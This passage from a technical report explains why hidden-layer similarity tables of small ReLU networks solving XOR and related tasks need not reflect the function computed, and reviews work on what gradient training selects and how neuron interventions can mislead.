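For the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), the difference network's hidden outputs are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so their similarity is 0. The stripe network's hidden output is (1, 0) for both inputs, so the similarity is 1. Theiss and colleagues found that the tables of solutions from opposite families were nearly uncorrelated.

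The two families compute different functions, so we would expect their hidden layers to differ somewhat. But hidden layers can differ just as much when two networks compute exactly the same function.

### Changing the hidden layer but not the output

Scaling is one way to change a network's hidden activity without changing its output. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its output weight by 10, the network's output stays the same, but the neuron's activity becomes 10 times larger and its contribution to the similarity table becomes 100 times larger.

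Two copies of a neuron with output weights of 0.3 and 0.7 can also replace a single neuron with an output weight of 1. The neuron's activity then appears twice in the table.

The most drastic change is to add one of the zero groups described earlier. Take the difference network and add two copies of the neuron ReLU(x1 + x2), one with an output weight of 1 and the other with −1. The output is still |x1 − x2|, but the similarity table changes completely:

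| Pair of inputs | Difference network | Stripe network | Difference network with added pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| (0, 0) and any other | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is exactly twice the stripe network's. Someone comparing the enlarged network with the stripe network would find a perfect correlation and might conclude that they solve XOR the same way.

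Theiss and colleagues separate the two parts of such a table by grouping all the neurons that switch on the same line, whichever side of it they are active on. For each group, they multiply each neuron's output weight by the length of its incoming weight vector, including the bias, and add up the results. If the total is not zero, the network's output bends at that line, and the line is essential; otherwise, the output has no bend there.

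Both original neurons of the difference network switch on the line x1 = x2, where the total is √2 + √2 = 2√2. The added pair switches on the line x1 + x2 = 0, where the total is √2 − √2 = 0. The essential part of the similarity table comes from neurons on essential lines, and the auxiliary part comes from the rest. In the enlarged network, the last column of the table above is all auxiliary.

The function therefore determines where some neurons must switch. Theiss and colleagues prove that these operations, and others of the same kind, always leave at least one neuron on each essential line. They don't determine which side of the line that neuron is on for. The equality test from earlier in this report has a mirror image:

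ReLU(z + 1) − 2 ReLU(z) + ReLU(z − 1) = ReLU(−z − 1) − 2 ReLU(−z) + ReLU(1 − z)

At z = 5, all three neurons on the left are active and all three on the right are inactive. At z = −5, the reverse is true. Both versions use the fewest neurons possible, because the tent bends in three places and each neuron can produce only one bend. So even the smallest possible network for a function may not have a unique set of hidden features.

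### How far the hidden layer can vary

A network with more neurons can compute the same function with a wider range of similarity tables. Theiss and colleagues prove that the range of possible correlations between these tables and any fixed reference table grows with width until it reaches a limit that is the same for every function.

When the test inputs are few and varied enough, a network can keep its function and still have a correlation as close as one likes to 1 or −1 with any reference table, including one from a brain recording. For images of 784 pixels, there can typically be at most 785 test images. For P test images, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 extra neurons are enough, which is 44 for ten images.

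Theiss and colleagues point out that a harder task need not leave a network less freedom in its hidden features. Fewer functions solve a harder task, but if researchers also use a larger network for it, the extra neurons restore the freedom.

### When small weights determine the representation

This freedom shrinks if training favours small weights. Suppose training finds the network with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases among all networks of the same width that compute a given function. Theiss and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, this network has no auxiliary activity and each essential line contributes to the similarity table in proportion to the size of its bend.

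In the example, the squared weights of the difference network add up to 6, and the cancelling pair adds another 6. The smallest possible sum for this function is 4√2, or about 5.66. We reach it by removing the pair and rescaling each original neuron until the length of its incoming weight vector equals the magnitude of its output weight, about 1.19.

The similarity table is unique if two conditions hold. First, neurons on the essential lines can produce the whole function at the given width without opposing output weights on the same line. Second, every combination of changes in the neurons' on-sides changes the function. Formally, the products of each line's total and its normal vector must be linearly independent. All six XOR solutions meet both conditions, and adding neurons doesn't change their minimum-weight tables.

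The equality test fails the second condition because its mirror image has equally small weights. With three to five neurons, there are two minimum-weight tables. With six or more, the network can mix the two versions in any proportion, so the tables form a continuous range.

Penalising hidden activity instead of incoming weights can also make the table unique, but this depends on the test inputs. If the network is ReLU(x − 2) and the test inputs are −1, 0 and 1, the neuron outputs zero on all of them. Its incoming weight can then grow without penalty while its output weight shrinks towards zero, so no minimum exists.

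The minimum-weight criterion also doesn't determine whether the difference network or the stripe network is preferred, because it applies only among networks that compute the same function. Nor does it establish whether ordinary training ends up near the minimum.

### What training selects for a linear target

In *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) answer this question for a very simple target, a linear function of the inputs. They train networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and no biases, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to update both layers together after each example.

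If the target is x1, two neurons can fit it exactly as ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1), and no other pair can, apart from scaling and order. With four or more neurons, infinitely many other exact fits exist. One is

½[ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2)] + ½[ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1)] = x1.

None of these four neurons responds to x1 alone. The error is zero for every input, so training would never change a network that started with these weights.

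Tsikouras and colleagues prove that training from very small weights nevertheless brings every neuron close to the direction of x1 or its opposite. While the weights are small, the network outputs almost nothing, so the weight updates depend almost entirely on the target. Averaged over Gaussian inputs, these updates move every neuron with a positive output weight towards x1 and every neuron with a negative output weight towards −x1, whichever way the neuron currently points.

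The average pull on a neuron does not depend on the neuron's direction because the inputs are symmetric. Each example that activates the neuron pulls it in proportion to x1 times the input vector. Reversing the input's sign leaves this product unchanged but turns an active neuron off and an inactive one on. Every neuron therefore receives half the average pull it would receive if it were active on all inputs.

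The random initial weights determine how much each neuron contributes. Let A be the initial size of a neuron's output weight, and let B be the component of its initial incoming weights in the direction they will eventually take. The neuron's final share is roughly proportional to (A + B)². If two neurons both start with A = 1, but the first has B = 0.5 and the second has B = −0.5, the first ends up with about nine times the share of the second, because 1.5² is nine times 0.5².

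These shares do not have to affect the similarity table. If each neuron's incoming weight vector has the same length as its outgoing one, the neuron's activity is proportional to the square root of its share. Its contribution to the table is then proportional to its share, so the total does not depend on how the shares are divided among the neurons.

The aligned solutions also have the smallest possible total strength, which is the sum over neurons of each neuron's output weight times the length of its incoming weight vector. Training therefore comes close to minimizing total strength, even though the training objective doesn't include it. But Theiss and colleagues' theorem about small weights doesn't cover this case, because a linear function has no bends and therefore no essential lines.

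The proof assumes a tiny learning rate, nearly equal starting sizes, at least a quarter of the neurons with each output sign, and no neuron more than 120° from its eventual direction. It does not cover targets that require bends, such as XOR.

### How groups of neurons learn XOR

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, studied XOR with four noisy clusters of points in a high-dimensional space. They trained only the first layer and mislabelled some of the training examples. After one training step, the network was roughly a linear classifier that matched every training label, including the wrong ones, but did no better than chance on new examples. Later its neurons turned towards the four cluster centres, and it classified nearly all new examples correctly while still matching every training label. The early and late networks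 therefore give the same answers on the training data but have different hidden features.

Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, train both layers on a harder version of the XOR task. The inputs are Gaussian with d coordinates. The label is positive if x1 and x2 have opposite signs, and the other coordinates are noise. Many points lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, so no gap separates the classes.

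The neurons form four blocks. Those with positive output weights align with (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and those with negative output weights align with (1, 1) or (−1, −1). While the output is small, each neuron grows almost independently of the others. Neurons later grow at different rates, but the average strengths of the blocks stay nearly equal. Once the output is large enough for the neurons to affect one another, the proof follows the blocks rather than single neurons.

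If the blocks are perfectly balanced and aligned, the network computes a multiple of

|x1 − x2| − |x1 + x2|,

which is positive exactly when x1 and x2 have opposite signs. This is the sum of the most common solution from each of the two XOR families. For inputs of 0 and 1, those solutions are |d| − ½ and ½ − |s − 1|, and adding them removes the thresholds. A network with two neurons has room for only one of these features, but a wide one can learn both. The answer to "which feature does XOR training produce?" can therefore depend on the number of neurons.

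The proof requires small starting weights, a width that grows as a power of the number of inputs d, and a fresh batch of examples at every step. In the later phase, it also relies on an approximation that ignores the noise coordinates in part of the gradient and treats the blocks as exactly equal. The proven bound on the loss shrinks only as 1/√(log log d), which is still about 0.62 for a million inputs, before multiplying by an unknown constant. Simulations of ordinary size also showed the four blocks and are better evidence about practical networks than the bound.

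### Gates that move towards a decision tree

For larger tasks, it is usually hard to say which hidden features training should find. *Deep Networks Learn Features from Local Discontinuities in the Label Function* (Banerjee, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem by generating labels from a decision tree. Each node tests which side of a hyperplane the input lies on, and the results determine whether the label is positive or negative. Labels can change only at these hyperplanes, so the researchers knew in advance which features to look for.

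In their trees, the first split is uninformative on its own, because both sides contain as many positive as negative examples. Similarly, in XOR, knowing only the sign of x1 doesn't help to predict the label, but among inputs with a positive x2, the sign of x1 determines the label. Banerjee and colleagues call this a local discontinuity, and they suggest that such discontinuities attract a network's switching surfaces during training.

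In a deep ReLU network these surfaces bend, which makes them hard to compare with a tree's hyperplanes. The researchers therefore designed the Deep Linearly Gated Network (DLGN), which splits the two jobs of a ReLU between two networks. One network has no activation functions and computes only whether each gate is open. Because a stack of linear maps is linear, every gate, however deep, switches at a hyperplane in the input space. The other network gives each path through the gates a fixed value. The output is the sum of the values of the paths whose gates are all open. During training, a smooth sigmoid replaces each gate's sudden switch so that the gates can learn.

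In the main example, the inputs had 100 coordinates, the tree had 15 nodes and the DLGN had 80 gates. The gate closest to each node's hyperplane was between 72° and 80° away before training and between 3° and 6° away after it. After training, thirteen gates were within 17° of the first split, eight were near the two splits below it, and one or two were near each of the other twelve. The other 44 gates were not close to any node.

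The number of gates near a hyperplane thus shows roughly how high it is in the tree. Banerjee and colleagues used this to extract a tree. They trained a DLGN, took the centre of the largest cluster of gates as the first split, divided the data accordingly, and repeated the process on each half with a new DLGN. The result contains hyperplanes taken directly from the gates, without retraining, though it comes from several networks rather than one. These are the test accuracies for trees with four levels:

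| Inputs | DLGN | Extracted tree | ReLU network | Kernel method (SVM) | Greedy tree (CART) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96.1% | 93.1% | 90.6% | 76.5% | 57.3% |
| 100 | 94.3% | 88.2% | 82.3% | 66.8% | 54.5% |
| 500 | 65.1% | 62.5% | 62.1% | 62.3% | 51.5% |

The extracted tree works well for 20 and 100 inputs. With 500, no method does much better than the others, and the DLGN does not learn the tree well enough for the extraction to be useful.

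The features also depend on how the gates are parameterized. In the standard DLGN, the first-layer gates hardly moved during training. They did move in a version that stored each gate's hyperplane directly, although both versions can represent the same gates.

Banerjee and colleagues conjecture this attraction but don't prove it. The conjecture fits Özkan and Hirsch's finding that training moved a ReLU network's switches towards the gap between two kinds of tumour. But it cannot hold for every ReLU neuron. In Braun and Imaizumi's XOR network, the labels change on the axes x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, but the neurons switch on the diagonals x1 = x2 and x1 = −x2. A DLGN's output jumps where a gate switches, so a gate has to lie where the labels change, whereas a ReLU network's output only bends where a neuron switches and can cross zero elsewhere.

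### Testing whether a network uses a feature

The output of the enlarged difference network, the one with the cancelling pair, does not depend on the number of active inputs, x1 + x2. Yet either of the added neurons gives this number exactly, and the network's similarity table matches that of the stripe network, which does use the number. Testing whether a network uses the number therefore requires an intervention.

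Some interventions also give the wrong answer. Here are several ways to change the added pair at the input (1, 1), where both neurons output 2:

| Change to the added pair | Network output |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Set only the neuron with output weight 1 to zero | −2 |
| Set both neurons to zero | 0 |
| Give both neurons their values for (0, 1) | 0 |
| Give one its value for (0, 1) and the other its value for (0, 0) | 1 or −1 |

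When two neurons carry the same feature but their contributions to the output cancel, changing one neuron at a time makes the feature look important, while changing both together correctly shows no effect. Causal scrubbing should therefore take both replacement activations from the same input. Duplicate neurons cause the opposite error. If each carries half of a signal, removing only one underestimates how much the network relies on that signal.

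Scaling a neuron also changes the effect of an intervention of fixed size. Adding 1 to the neuron's output has a tenth of the effect if scaling makes its output weight ten times smaller. Replacing the output with its value for another input affects the network the same way before and after scaling.

In a network with one hidden layer, the weights show which neurons to change together, because neurons that duplicate or cancel one another switch between active and inactive at the same hyperplane. In trained networks, these hyperplanes may match only approximately. Deeper networks can also hide or merge information between layers in ways that Theiss and colleagues' list of operations does not cover, so testing one group of neurons together does not rule out every alternative.

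We can avoid the problem of hidden groups by changing the inputs instead. For example, the difference network and the stripe network still give different outputs at (0.5, 0.5), however many cancelling neurons we add. But this tests only the function, so it cannot show which neurons compute it.

At z = 5, removing the middle neuron changes the output from 0 to 10 in one of the mirrored equality tests and has no effect in the other. So one network can use a particular neuron even though another does the same job without it.

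A claim about what training generally produces must be tested on many networks. Of the 296 converged networks with two ReLU neurons that Theiss and colleagues trained, 140 solve XOR by comparing the two inputs.
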